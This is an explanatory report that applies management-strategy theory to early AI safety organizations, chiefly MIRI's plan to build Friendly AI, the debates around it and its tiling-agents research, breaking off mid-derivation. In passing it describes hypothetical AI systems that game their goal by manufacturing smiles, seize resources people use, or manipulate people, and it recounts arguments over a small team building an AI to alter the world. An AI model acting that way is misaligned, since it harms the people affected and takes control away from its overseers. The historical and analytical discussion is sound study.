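# Intended and realized strategies of early AI safety organizations

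## What do intended, realized and emergent strategy mean?

The first organizations devoted to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, appeared between 2000 and the mid-2010s. Much of what they went on to do does not match the plans they published. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the oldest of them in July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until January 2013, when it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005 to study threats to humanity's long-term prospects; the university closed it in 2024. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches people to reason and decide better, began as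 a project at MIRI and took its name in 2012. The Future of Life Institute, whose founders include the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, has worked since 2014 through grants, open letters and advocacy. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now named Coefficient Giving, became the field's main early funder. It had given MIRI alone over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

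Most of what these organizations wrote relies on two terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, unlike a program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. A capable system can fail at this. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for how little dirt its camera detects can score well by covering the camera. In an FAQ, MIRI divides the technical work into three groups of problems. Engineers must learn how to specify a highly autonomous system that reliably pursues any fixed goal at all, they must give it the goal people actually want, and they must make it tolerant of error, since they will probably get some of this wrong.

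### Strategy as a pattern

In ordinary speech, a strategy is a plan that leaders make in advance. Henry Mintzberg, a management scholar at McGill University in Montreal, found this meaning too narrow for studying how organizations form their strategies. In *Patterns in Strategy Formation* (1978), he defined strategy instead as "a pattern in a stream of decisions". A researcher could then list an organization's decisions year by year, look for consistency, and only afterwards ask whether anyone had intended it. Two of the first cases studied this way were Volkswagenwerk from 1934 to 1974 and the United States government in Vietnam from 1950 to 1973.

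Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, switched from looking for patterns in streams of decisions to looking for them in streams of actions, because a decision is itself a kind of intention and may never lead to anything. Mintzberg kept this wording in *Tracking Strategies*, his book reporting the whole series of studies. Most of the studies followed an organization for three or four decades, and one covered a century and a half, so the 26 years from 2000 to 2026 are a fairly short period for this method.

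In *Reflecting on the Strategy Process* (1999), Mintzberg and Joseph Lampel later identified ten schools of thought about strategy, three on how leaders should make it and seven on how they do. The 1985 terms are descriptive, so calling a strategy unplanned doesn't mean it is worse.

A diagram early in the 1985 paper relates intended strategy, which is what the leaders planned before acting, to realized strategy, which is the pattern in what the organization did. Mintzberg and Waters call the part of the intended strategy that was carried out deliberate. The part that was not carried out is unrealized strategy. Realized strategy can also include emergent strategies, which are patterns that formed without intentions, or in spite of them. A single improvisation does not qualify as emergent strategy, since a pattern needs some consistency over time.

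A strategy is perfectly deliberate only if it meets three conditions. First, the organization must have had precise intentions, concrete enough before anyone acted that nobody can doubt what its leaders wanted. Second, virtually everyone in the organization must have shared those intentions or at least accepted them from the leaders, so one founder's private hope does not count. Third, the intentions must have been realized exactly as meant, without interference from markets, technology or politics, which is possible only where the surroundings are predictable, harmless or under the organization's control. Mintzberg and Waters doubted that any real strategy meets all three. They expected perfectly emergent strategies to be about as rare, since these require consistent action that nobody in the organization intended. Real strategies therefore lie in between, and asking which condition failed,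 and how badly, is usually more informative than arguing over the label. A small charity trying to influence a technology that other people build seems to have almost no chance of meeting the third condition.

### From planned to imposed

Mintzberg and Waters placed eight types of strategy along this continuum. The types differ in who holds the intention and how much control that person has over everybody else.

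A planned strategy is the closest to perfectly deliberate. Leaders write down precise intentions, back them with budgets and controls, and work in an environment stable enough for the plan to be carried out. The studies found planned strategies where organizations had to commit large sums far in advance. The examples were a mining company opening an ore body in a remote part of Quebec and Air Canada, which matched its purchases of expensive jets to a fairly fixed set of routes.

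In an entrepreneurial strategy, the intention is one person's vision, and that person controls the organization closely enough to impose it. Young and small organizations often work this way. The strategy is fairly deliberate because the staff follow the leader's will. But the leader may never have written the vision down, leaves the details to be settled along the way, and can change the vision overnight. When a founder changes direction, the organization's conduct looks inconsistent to a historian, even though it followed the founder's intention at every moment.

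An ideological strategy rests on a vision that members share as their own. The vision often began with a charismatic founder who no longer controls it. It changes slowly because everyone who holds it has to change their mind together, and people tend to reinterpret a creed before they abandon it. Mintzberg and Waters judged ideological strategies highly deliberate, perhaps second only to planned ones. None of their own studies covered such an organization, so they relied on other people's research on kibbutzim, certain colleges and some charities. The evidence for this type is therefore thinner than for neighbouring types.

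Leaders with only partial control can use an umbrella strategy, in which they set broad boundaries and let others choose what to do within them. The partners of an architectural firm in the studies wanted distinctive, highly visible buildings, and within that limit the firm designed arts centres, offices and hotels. The umbrella can also be a goal, as when NASA in the 1960s had to put a man on the moon and thousands of specialists worked out how. Leaders set the boundary deliberately, and the activity within it emerges from other people's choices. If somebody strays outside, the leaders can stop them, wait and see, or move the boundary, though a boundary they move every time reflects little intention.

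In a process strategy, leaders control people and procedure but leave the content of the strategy to others. The headquarters of a conglomerate, for example, appoints the division heads and sets up the financial controls, and the division heads decide what their businesses will do. Headquarters still has considerable influence, because its choice of people strongly affects what they decide. Among grantmakers, a funder that announces a topic and pays for any serious approach to it has an umbrella strategy, while one that picks able people and lets them find the topic has a process strategy, though in practice funders mix the two.

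The examples for two more types come from the National Film Board of Canada, a government film producer. In an unconnected strategy, a person or unit with enough freedom follows a pattern of its own. From the 1940s the Film Board steadily released a small number of experimental films that its leaders had not planned, and up to 1960 one film-maker, Norman McLaren, made nearly all of them. Such a strategy can be deliberate for the person or unit but emergent for the organization. A consensus strategy forms when many people converge on a pattern without direction from above. In the 1950s Film Board staff argued about making films for television, then one film-maker made one and colleagues soon followed.

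The last type is the imposed strategy, a pattern that an organization's environment or a powerful outsider forces on it. In Air Canada's early years, the government minister who controlled the airline made it buy and fly a particular aircraft, which nobody at the airline had intended. Circumstances can also impose a strategy without anyone giving an order. Air Canada later chose to fly jets and then wide-body aircraft, but Mintzberg and Waters doubted that any major airline could have chosen otherwise. Leaders in this position tend to adopt the forced course as their own and write it into the next plan, which makes it look deliberate on paper. To show that a strategy was imposed, one therefore has to find the outside pressure and ask what else the organization could have done.

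### A plan that never happened and a plan that failed

The Vietnam study illustrates that whether a strategy was realized is separate from whether it succeeded, a distinction that matters more for the early AI safety organizations than any of the eight types. President John F. Kennedy intended to provide American advisers to the South Vietnamese army, but the advisers became combatants, and to that extent his intention went unrealized. Lyndon Johnson decided in 1965 to escalate the war. Military planners worked out the details, and the war escalated more than Johnson had wanted without achieving its objective. Mintzberg and Waters count Johnson's intention as realized, even though the strategy was unsuccessful. Deliberateness does not predict success either. Mintzberg and Waters had seen planned strategies fail badly, and they counted McLaren's experimental films among the emergent strategies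 that did well.

Suppose a charity plans to hire ten mathematicians to solve some problem. If it never hires them, the strategy is unrealized. If it hires them and they work for eight years without solving anything useful, the strategy is realized but unsuccessful. People looking back will probably say the plan failed in both cases, but they should draw different lessons. Eight years of fruitless work is some evidence that the idea was bad or the problem too hard. An untried idea remains about as promising as it was, and people should ask why nobody tried it.

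The distinction is harder to apply when a plan has more than one stage. An organization may intend to work out a theory and then build a machine from it. If it does all the research it intended but fails to find the theory, it never starts building the machine. The research plan was then realized but unsuccessful, and the plan to build the machine was unrealized, so calling the whole plan either realized or unrealized would be wrong about one of the stages.

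### Abandoned and absorbed intentions

The 1985 scheme has no term for what happens to an intention after its holder gives it up. This matters for the early AI safety organizations because they exchanged staff, donors and ideas freely. This report therefore adds two labels that are not Mintzberg's, "abandoned" and "absorbed."

Classifying an intention as abandoned or absorbed requires a dated statement in which an organization's leaders committed themselves to a plan, and later evidence that they dropped it, either by announcing so or by no longer giving it people and money. The intention is abandoned if no later plan, of the same organization or any other, carries on its aim, its ideas or its people's work. It is absorbed if one can name the plan or organization that received it and show what was passed on, such as an aim that the recipient restated, ideas that it used and credited, or people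 who moved and kept working on the same thing. A resemblance is not enough, since two groups can reach the same idea separately. A change of job is not enough either, unless the person kept working on the same thing.

The Singularity Summit, a conference that MIRI ran every year from 2006 to 2012, illustrates the test. Singularity University, a California education company, acquired it in December 2012 but, according to Timelines, did not continue its original tradition. Some of the Summit's characteristics later appeared in EA Global, the conference series of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Amy Willey Labenz, who had been executive producer of the Summits at MIRI, organized EA Global in some years. By the test, EA Global has a better claim to have absorbed the Summit than Singularity University does.

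A finding of abandonment is less certain than a finding of absorption, because it rests on not having found a successor, and one may still turn up. Absorption does not imply that an intention succeeded or was even realized, since the successor may also fail to carry it out. If an organization carried out a plan for years before abandoning it, those years still count as deliberate strategy.

### Reading intentions from documents

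Realized strategy leaves fairly solid evidence, such as payrolls, grants, publications, and projects that open and close. Intentions survive mostly in documents, which people write for a purpose. An organization's intention may also be an agreement between people who wanted different things. The strategy textbook from CUNY Pressbooks defines intended strategy as strategy "as conceived by the top management team" and treats it as already a product of bargaining and compromise.

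Bylaws are dated and official, as are the mission statements that American charities enter on Form 990, their annual tax return. But both set out what an organization may do, which is usually broader than what it plans to do. In 2013 MIRI's reported purposes came to include "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals" (quoted in Timelines). That clause alone doesn't show whether the leaders expected this to become necessary. Official wording also lags behind events. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page lists an audit for 2023, the year MIRI turned towards policy and communications, but the goals it gives still centre on "a theory of extraordinarily reliable and robust AI agent designs".

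Strategy posts, the essays in which leaders explain their priorities to supporters, normally come closest to the real intention because they give reasons and rank some aims above others. But a post may appear after the change it explains. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published in January 2024, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, described a shift that the organization had made in 2023. A document like that is partly a plan and partly a description of what people were already doing. Mintzberg treated this as the usual case in *Rethinking Strategic Planning Part II* (1994). He argued that formal planning does not create strategies and should be used to work out the consequences of strategies that leaders have reached some other way.

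The tone of a strategy announcement can also mislead. In 2022 Yudkowsky published an April Fools' post, part joke and part sincere despair, announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Two years later, a commenter on Bourgon's post called Yudkowsky's post a fake strategy update. Another commenter defended MIRI's honesty but still thought Yudkowsky's post was "needlessly confusing".

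Fundraising pages show what an organization asked donors to pay for, which is a commitment of sorts. Because these pages are written to persuade, they tend to overstate ambitions and understate doubts. Copies on other websites also go out of date without anyone noticing. Benevity's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an entry on a workplace-giving platform, says MIRI's "current research" deals largely with reflection, an AI's ability to reason about its own behaviour in a principled way. That programme dates from well before MIRI turned to policy.

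Documents from one organization in the same year can also disagree. When MIRI took its present name in January 2013, its executive director told supporters that the core mission remained the same and that a generic name would leave room to change its activities (Muehlhauser, 2013). But the mission on its tax form changed that year. It helps to ask who had to approve each document or whom it had to persuade, and then to check whether the organization directed its money and staff accordingly.

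That last check is risky because anyone who infers intentions from actions will find that every strategy was deliberate. Critics of Mintzberg's framework have pressed this point further. Mintzberg and Waters recalled the king in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who can command the sun to set provided he waits for the right time of day. Evidence of an intention therefore has to come from before the action. Later spending can show that the leaders were serious about a plan, but it cannot establish that they had one.

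### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a hydrologist founds a charity, the Weir Trust, in 2001 to prevent deaths from river floods. Its founding plan is to install warning sensors on forty rivers within five years, hold flood drills in schools, and print an atlas of flood risk.

By 2006 the forty rivers have their sensors. This matches the plan, so the strategy is deliberate, and it is entrepreneurial because the hydrologist directed all of it in person. Deaths do not fall, because the warnings reach the villages too late, so this part of the plan is realized but unsuccessful. The trust never starts the school drills. It hires two teachers to write the lessons but runs short of money, and the county fire service then hires both teachers, finishes their lessons and runs the drills. For the trust, the drills are an unrealized strategy, and the intention behind them is absorbed.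 The board drops the atlas in 2004 and nobody else attempts one, so it is unrealized and abandoned. That classification would change if someone discovered that a university had been working from the draft maps.

Meanwhile, farmers have started ringing the sensor technicians in dry summers to ask about water levels. The technicians each answer, and by 2009 staff spend half their hours on drought advice without anyone deciding that they should. This is an emergent strategy of the consensus type. In 2010 the environment ministry makes the trust's sensor permits conditional on sending in every reading, and the trust sets up a data office to comply, which is an imposed strategy. The hydrologist retires, and the new director hires good regional managers and lets them find their own projects, which is a process strategy. If the director had instead let them do anything that concerned rivers, it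 would have been an umbrella strategy.

In 2011 the director publishes a strategy paper that names drought advice and data collection as the trust's two priorities. Both are now intended strategies, and they will be deliberate ones if the trust keeps pursuing them. Someone who later finds only this paper will assume that both were intended from the start. The bylaws still give the trust's purpose as preventing flood deaths, so a person who reads only those will not learn that either strategy existed.

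## Did MIRI plan to build the first safe AGI itself?

At least initially, MIRI did plan to build the first safe AGI itself. In an April 2001 notice posted by the Foresight Institute (2001), Yudkowsky wrote that the long-term purpose of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, was "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching a seed AI. A seed AI is a program that can understand and rewrite its own code, so that each version can make a better one until the result is far more intelligent than any person. The Singularity was the name for the break in history that would follow.

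### From speeding up AGI to making it safe

According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's founders originally wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. If that were true, nobody would need to work out good goals for the AI in advance.

Yudkowsky gave up the assumption that a superintelligence would be kind by default while studying what he called Friendly AI, a self-improving AI with humane goals that stay fixed as it rewrites itself. A system can understand human morality very well and still pursue something else. The same update dates MIRI's turn to this problem to around 2003. The Foresight Institute notice already lists Friendly AI among MIRI's subjects, along with an effort to "evangelize" it to other AI projects, so this was probably a change in priority. MIRI still aimed to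 build the machine, because without that assumption it mattered even more who built the first superintelligence.

MIRI's official mission softened gradually, according to the tax-form wordings in a machine-written chronology posted in the comments under Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). In 2000 the mission was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI, and in 2007 it was to develop safe, stable and self-modifying AGI. By 2010 it was to develop the theory and particulars of such systems and to improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology. These wordings are second-hand, so they are weaker evidence than Yudkowsky's own words. In a video that was online by 2011, which another commenter transcribed, Yudkowsky described the job of a research fellow at the Institute as working out how to build a Friendly AI and then building one. He said that someone had to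 do it, and that "'Someone' is us."

Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, was less sure. In *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), he explained that MIRI's new bylaws, under which it would implement such an intelligence only "as necessary", were a compromise with Yudkowsky. MIRI had been founded to build such an intelligence, and its founder, Yudkowsky, usually talked about MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI. Muehlhauser hoped it would never come to that, and noted that few people gave a non-profit research organization much chance of building AI first. But he would not rule it out, because the world's elites might ignore the problem until AI was only a few decades away, which would leave too little time for the mathematics.

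### What the machine was supposed to want

A superintelligence that will shape the long-term future needs a goal, and any fixed list of rules would preserve its writers' mistakes. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the goal. The AI would extrapolate from people's current wishes by modeling what they would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and had become more like the people they wished to be. It would then act on the wishes that these improved versions of humanity share, and hold back where they still conflict. "Volition" here means what a person wants underneath a stated request. For example, someone who asks for the left-hand box because they wrongly believe it holds a diamond wants the diamond.

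A utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. Yudkowsky wanted to give the AI a meta-utility function, a rule for working out which utility function to adopt as it learned more about people. At an October 2013 strategy meeting, whose transcript MIRI published, he gave a small example of what this requires. People feel losses more strongly than equal gains, so the AI would have to work out what a person would want without that bias. An AI whose only goal was to manipulate people would need to predict the bias, but would have no reason to work out what they would want without it.

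Others at the meeting thought this made the problem look harder than it was. Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought a capable system could probably distinguish real flourishing from whatever makes people say yes. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, expected an AI to form a concept of people's actual desires in order to predict them. But Steinhardt conceded much of Yudkowsky's point by agreeing that the AI would not automatically act on that concept.

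CEV was a long-term aim more than a specification. By 2013 Yudkowsky had set it aside as too difficult for the time being. He expected choosing the AI's goal to be about 10 percent of the work, and the other 90 percent to be building the rest of the AI rigorously enough that the goal would survive self-improvement.

### Why a small team might get there first

The plan depended on Yudkowsky's expectation that an AI's abilities would shoot up once it could improve itself (people around MIRI called this "foom"). A small lead could then be decisive, so a team would not have to outproduce the industry for years. The plan was also more plausible if ideas were scarcer than hardware. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who defended some of this reasoning in 2025, still thinks superintelligence needs ideas far more than computing power.

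Secrecy was another reason to keep the team small. If nine-tenths of the work on Friendly AI is work on AI in general, publishing it would also help careless builders. A small team could also abandon a design it could not show to be safe. Around 2011 Carl Shulman, who wrote often about MIRI's strategy, argued that having people who would do so was a main purpose of organizing such a team.

None of this shows that a careful team would be faster. Muehlhauser thought the quickest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". A team that insisted on understanding every part could not take that route. At the 2013 meeting, Muehlhauser raised the obvious objection that a non-profit was unlikely to build Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI, and called it quite reasonable. Yudkowsky replied, "I don't really process things in those terms."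 He looked at the problem and tried to pull resources towards it, which explains why someone would start but not why they would expect to finish first.

### Recruiting through LessWrong and the Summit

MIRI had few of the people and little of the money that a team would need. By its own account, from about 2006 to 2012 it focused mainly on building communities concerned with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) and with general problem-solving. One was LessWrong, a forum that grew up around the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. Another gathered at the annual Singularity Summit.

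The Singularity Institute's 2011 strategic plan listed LessWrong and the Singularity Summit as ways to mobilize "human capital and other resources". The institute planned to recruit supporters through LessWrong, find corporate sponsors for the Summit, which was starting to make a profit, and perhaps take the event abroad. It also planned to hire more researchers to work on open problems in Friendly AI theory, so the communities were at least partly a means to the research.

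The Institute did attract attention. GiveWell's blog post *Singularity Summit* (2010) mentions several requests for a view on donating to the Institute. The writer knew the subject only from LessWrong, the blog Overcoming Bias and conversations with the Institute's president, Michael Vassar. GiveWell was interested in the community because many people in it thought analytically about how to do as much good as possible. This contact proved valuable, since Open Philanthropy later grew out of GiveWell.

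Persuading people to believe in the plan was harder. In February 2011, GiveWell told the Institute that many impressive people had loose ties to it, such as speaking at the Summit, but that few endorsed its mission and its ability to carry it out, according to notes of the conversation (Open Philanthropy, 2011). Researchers also came slowly. One participant in the 2025 discussion entered the field around 2011 after reading the Sequences, then studied mathematics at university, and didn't move to the San Francisco Bay Area until 2015.

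MIRI was founded to build an AI, but according to Muehlhauser it spent most of its history mainly on community-building, rationality training and strategy research. He said that by late 2013 the Center for Applied Rationality, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism had taken over most of this work. That left MIRI free to concentrate on mathematics.

### What five people expected in October 2013

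Karnofsky called the meeting of October 27, 2013, because the strategy kept coming up as a bad one in conversations with friends, though he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why. Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Steinhardt and Dario Amodei attended. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements that all five had approved, with a 62-page edited transcript.

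According to Yudkowsky, civilization was not handling the problem and probably would not start, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He thought the work did not have to happen "in MIRI's basement", but it did have to happen in a project that had, from the very beginning, taken safety far more seriously than any existing AI project. He had never had much hope of approaching an AGI project thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world, and handing over results that would make its system safe.

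The reason was mainly technical. A designer who starts from a safe architecture can specify where the system may use any method. For example, it does not matter how one part finds a proof if another part checks it. A designer who starts with a powerful assembly of opaque parts probably cannot add that architecture later. A long record of good behaviour would also give little assurance, because a system that becomes superintelligent enters conditions in which nobody has tested it. For example, an AI that seeks smiles might make people happy ten thousand times because it has no other way to get them. Once it could manufacture smiling faces directly, it would do that instead.

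Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible. They thought an AI with such a crude goal would have broken down long before it became dangerous. Steinhardt also believed that statistical methods could be made robust, and doubted that logic-based approaches would scale to human-level AI. The two sides were closer on some points. When Amodei asked whether a visual system built by Google could go into a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky was basically happy with that, provided its algorithm was well understood and it supplied beliefs without making decisions, especially about changing the AI itself.

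They disagreed more about who else would work on the problem. Karnofsky thought it was "too big for you and your team" and wanted it to become an academic field like string theory. He expected better AI tools to make the hardest parts easier later, and said governments had taken control of dangerous technologies in the past. Amodei agreed that people would rally behind safety fairly readily. Yudkowsky said the Foresight Institute's failure to engage academics on nanotechnology had informed much of MIRI's strategy. To him, academics who proposed ideas for Friendly AI did not seem to attack their own proposals as a computer security expert would. He expected to have to solve at least half of a problem before anyone outside MIRI could take it up, while Steinhardt and Amodei thought a clear description in English would be enough.

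Yudkowsky would have changed his mind if he had seen a believable path on which everyone learns how to build a Friendly AI and yet nobody could have built an AGI five years earlier. Muehlhauser was somewhere between the two sides. Much of his daily work was engaging academics, but he too worried that someone would use published knowledge about Friendly AI to build an unsafe AGI.

Each side foresaw part of what happened. A large research field did form, roughly as Karnofsky wanted, and companies have built very capable systems before anyone can align them reliably, as Yudkowsky feared. The group was worse at predicting the technology. When Yudkowsky remarked that neural networks had lost, Steinhardt answered that they were "the hottest thing around", and Yudkowsky replied that the newer kind had better theory behind it and more readable internals. The neural networks that companies later built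 were enormous and hard to interpret, which suited organizations with large budgets much better than a small team that wanted to understand every part.

### Was the plan bad on what people knew then?

MIRI eventually gave up its plan to build the first safe AGI itself, largely because alignment looked too hard. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had argued against the plan since 2004, thinks it would have been a bad plan even if alignment had turned out to be fairly easy, and that people could have seen this at the time. Dai made this argument in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* in December 2025.

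Part of it is that the team would have relied on its own metaethics, a theory of what moral claims mean and what could make them true, to choose the machine's goal, and philosophers remain divided on metaethics. Dai also worries about "illegible" safety problems, which are hard to notice or to explain to others. A small team could never be justifiably confident that it had found them all, so a cautious team would refuse to launch, making the plan pointless, and launching anyway would be reckless. Success would have been troubling too, because it would have given a few people world-altering power that most people, if informed, would not have trusted them with.

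Finally, Dai charges that the plan encouraged others to join the race and made it harder for people calling for a pause to get attention. The evidence offered is that Shane Legg first met the idea of AGI in a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000 and co-founded DeepMind ten years later, after Yudkowsky had introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Dai's alternative was to delay AI while using embryo selection or cloning to raise a generation of exceptionally intelligent people, who could then work on the problem.

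Byrnes argued the other side, partly as devil's advocate. He said that planning to build a Friendly AI and spreading the word about superintelligence were separate decisions, and that the evidence about Legg concerns the second. DeepMind's founders, he argued, probably did not expect MIRI to build anything powerful, so they had no reason to race it. This seems right, and it makes the charge about racing a rather weak objection to the building plan.

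Byrnes thought the other faults would affect any project that built superintelligence. A large international laboratory would also improvise its ethics, overlook hidden dangers and give a few people the chance to seize power. He argued that everyone already knew the plan was very bad, so critics had to show that something else was better. He doubted that more geniuses would help, because existing ones had done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI.

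That reply works less well for hidden dangers, where being small and secretive is itself a disadvantage. Dai pointed out that cryptographers have published proofs that a system is secure, which the whole research community could check, and learned years later that an assumption in the proof was false. A closed team in a hurry would have had far less checking on a much harder problem. Another commenter would still have wanted the plan carried out if the team had a real solution, had checked it many times and had found a sane and moral way to govern its use. Dai asked whether anyone had ever written down what that governance would be.

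The dispute continued in the comments under Richard Ngo's *What Just Happened*, a retrospective on the alignment field. A defender of MIRI argued that the plan had "failed gracefully" because its first step was to understand agency, rather than to spend money and computing power on systems nobody understood, so when that step failed there was no dangerous machine. This is a fair description of what happened, but it doesn't answer Dai's worry about what the team would have done if its theory had seemed to work. Dai thought the world was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas fell far short, because ideas that almost worked would have been much more dangerous.

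### The argument over "take over the world"

Dai's post originally described MIRI's plan as "to build a Friendly AI to take over the world" in order to reduce existential risk. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and had spent hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, objected. He remembered the plan as making technical progress on alignment, building a public field around it, and helping important decision-makers think more sanely. He saw an enormous moral difference between trying to take over the world and advising whoever is going to build AGI anyway to use it to prevent a catastrophe. He could not rule out that MIRI had also meant to build such a system, but he thought it unlikely and objected to people treating it as common knowledge.

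Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalled discussions there about using AI for an act big enough to change the whole strategic situation, and noted that MIRI had acknowledged, in writing about limited, task-directed AGI, how much power the users of such a system would hold. But Taylor thought it was unclear how far MIRI intended to carry out such an act itself. Dai changed the phrase to "world-altering" and explained that the post was about the years before Habryka knew MIRI, a difference in dates that accounts for much of the disagreement.

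The phrase "take over the world" describes the intended outcome of MIRI's earlier plan better than its motive. An AI that carried out CEV would have had the final say over the future, and its makers would have imposed it without asking anyone, but they meant it to follow humanity's considered wishes rather than their own.

### Whose plan it was, and when it lapsed

The plan to build a safe AGI was primarily Yudkowsky's, but the 2001 notice publicly committed the Institute to it as well. By 2013 the executive director no longer fully shared the plan, so it fails the second of Mintzberg and Waters's conditions. It most resembles an entrepreneurial strategy, though that type assumes tighter control than Yudkowsky had, since he had to bargain over two words in the bylaws. The plan is unrealized because MIRI never built a safe AGI. MIRI's original intention of speeding up AGI, which it dropped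 around 2003, is also unrealized. MIRI did carry out its recruiting, which was deliberate from at least 2011, when its leaders put it in writing. For the five years before that, the evidence of intention used here is mostly retrospective.

Nobody seems to have announced the end of the building plan. MIRI's bylaws reduced it to a fallback in early 2013. Eli Tyre, a participant in the 2025 discussion, believed that MIRI deliberately switched around 2016 from planning a CEV-guided system to planning a more limited one meant to stabilize the world, but he was not confident of the date. A commenter on Ngo's post asked for proof that MIRI still held the original plan in 2016. The reply cited MIRI's statements from around 2013 and the lack of any clear retraction, which is thin evidence. MIRI then kept most of its research confidential for four or five years, and Habryka finds it plausible that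 building an AI itself was a larger part of its strategy during that time. In December 2020 MIRI's leaders wrote that this research had largely failed, and in 2023 they turned to policy. The plan to build a CEV-guided AI therefore probably lapsed between 2013 and 2016, and any more modest plan for MIRI to build an AI itself had ended by 2023.

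## How was MIRI's mathematical research meant to make the first AGI safe, and what came of it?

At the start of 2013, research was MIRI's only full programme. Between January and March, its leaders spent dozens of hours deciding what kind of research to do, with advice from more than twenty outsiders. In a strategy post that April, MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

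MIRI's leaders doubted that further outreach would achieve much. The Future of Humanity Institute and a new Cambridge group, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, were also doing more of it, with university prestige that MIRI could not match. Strategy research seemed valuable, but very few people could do it well, and newcomers struggled to catch up because nobody had written up most of the existing analysis.

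Friendly AI theory had philosophical problems as well as mathematical ones. MIRI called a problem philosophical if nobody could yet state it precisely, such as how to extrapolate human values. A mathematician can start on a precisely stated problem right away, even without caring about AI. When MIRI posted a draft of one result, Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers commented within hours. MIRI hoped to turn the philosophical problems into mathematical ones over time, as Claude Shannon had done with the vague idea of information. Muehlhauser also expected technical problems to attract very able young people, some of whom would later think about strategy.

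Most of these are reasons why mathematics was easier to fund, easier to hand to strangers and more likely to be noticed. They provide little evidence about whether the safety of the first AGI would depend on the problems that people could state precisely in 2013.

The first year went roughly to plan. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, 35 researchers came to five workshops, and MIRI published about as much progress on Friendly AI as in the previous thirteen years combined, though Yudkowsky's unpublished work from those years was far larger. Nate Soares, who later became MIRI's executive director, learned enough mathematics from the textbooks on MIRI's course list to attend a workshop that year. But the participants were nearly all under 30, only three held faculty posts, and they later did less independent work on the problems than Muehlhauser had hoped. The senior researchers MIRI wanted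 to work with often complained that its work was not formal or clear enough.

### From theorems to a safe machine

*MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) describes the danger that motivated the research. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a superintelligent system would by default have a reason to take resources that people are using. Its makers would therefore have to aim it very precisely. In *2018 update our new research directions*, Soares (2018) argued that nobody understood "optimization" or "aiming" well enough to do this.

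Soares's remedy was "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He gave the example that at ten he could not make sense of subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation, and neither could the best mathematicians of 1700. At twenty he could, though he was not a better mathematician than they were, because others had since worked out the necessary concepts.

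MIRI's mathematicians meant to clarify the basic concepts for the people building AGI, not to give them theorems to use as blueprints. Once they had learned these concepts, the builders would be able to see what the alignment problem was and choose designs whose reasoning they could follow and check. Yudkowsky compared the situation to trying to land on the Moon before anyone had discovered calculus or Newtonian mechanics, which are needed to work out where to point the rocket.

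MIRI (2016) set this within a longer, optimistic scenario. A research community would first agree on the problems and produce formal tools for them. As the shape of AGI became clearer, researchers would cooperate to avoid a race. Some project would then prevent accidents and misuse with a limited AI system just capable enough for the task, so people could take their time aligning a fully autonomous one. MIRI (2017) expanded the scenario into eight steps and placed its own research at the step nearest the present, in which leading developers steer towards kinds of AI they can understand.

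MIRI controlled only the first of these steps. The mathematics also had to arrive in time, apply to the systems people were building, and reach developers who would change their plans because of it. Soares saw that it might not arrive in time. Evolution had produced human minds without anyone understanding how they worked, so companies might reach AGI by similar trial and error. In that case, the missing concepts would be needed to make AGI safe but not to build it, and a company in a hurry would have no commercial reason to wait for them.

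### The Löbian obstacle

Tiling agents, one of the first problems MIRI wrote up, are an example of this research. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of an early draft, describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which then do the same, like tiles repeating across a floor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked on the problem in the summer of 2009, and MIRI published their paper in June 2013.

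Suppose an AI, the parent, is considering whether to build an improved version of itself, the child. The parent acts only if it can prove that the action is safe, using a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. The child will follow the same rule with the same T. The parent cannot check each of the child's future actions in advance, because if it could predict them all, the child would hardly be more intelligent. It therefore needs a general argument: the child acts only when T proves the action safe, and whatever T proves is true, so whatever the child does is safe.

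The problem is the assumption "whatever T proves is true". Write □P for "T can prove P". To approve the child, the parent has to prove □P → P ("if T can prove P, then P") for every P that describes one of the child's actions as safe. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves □P → P, then T also proves P. *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* gives the following derivation.

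1. Take a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → P. In words, L means "if T can prove L, then P". Any T that can do enough arithmetic contains such a sentence.
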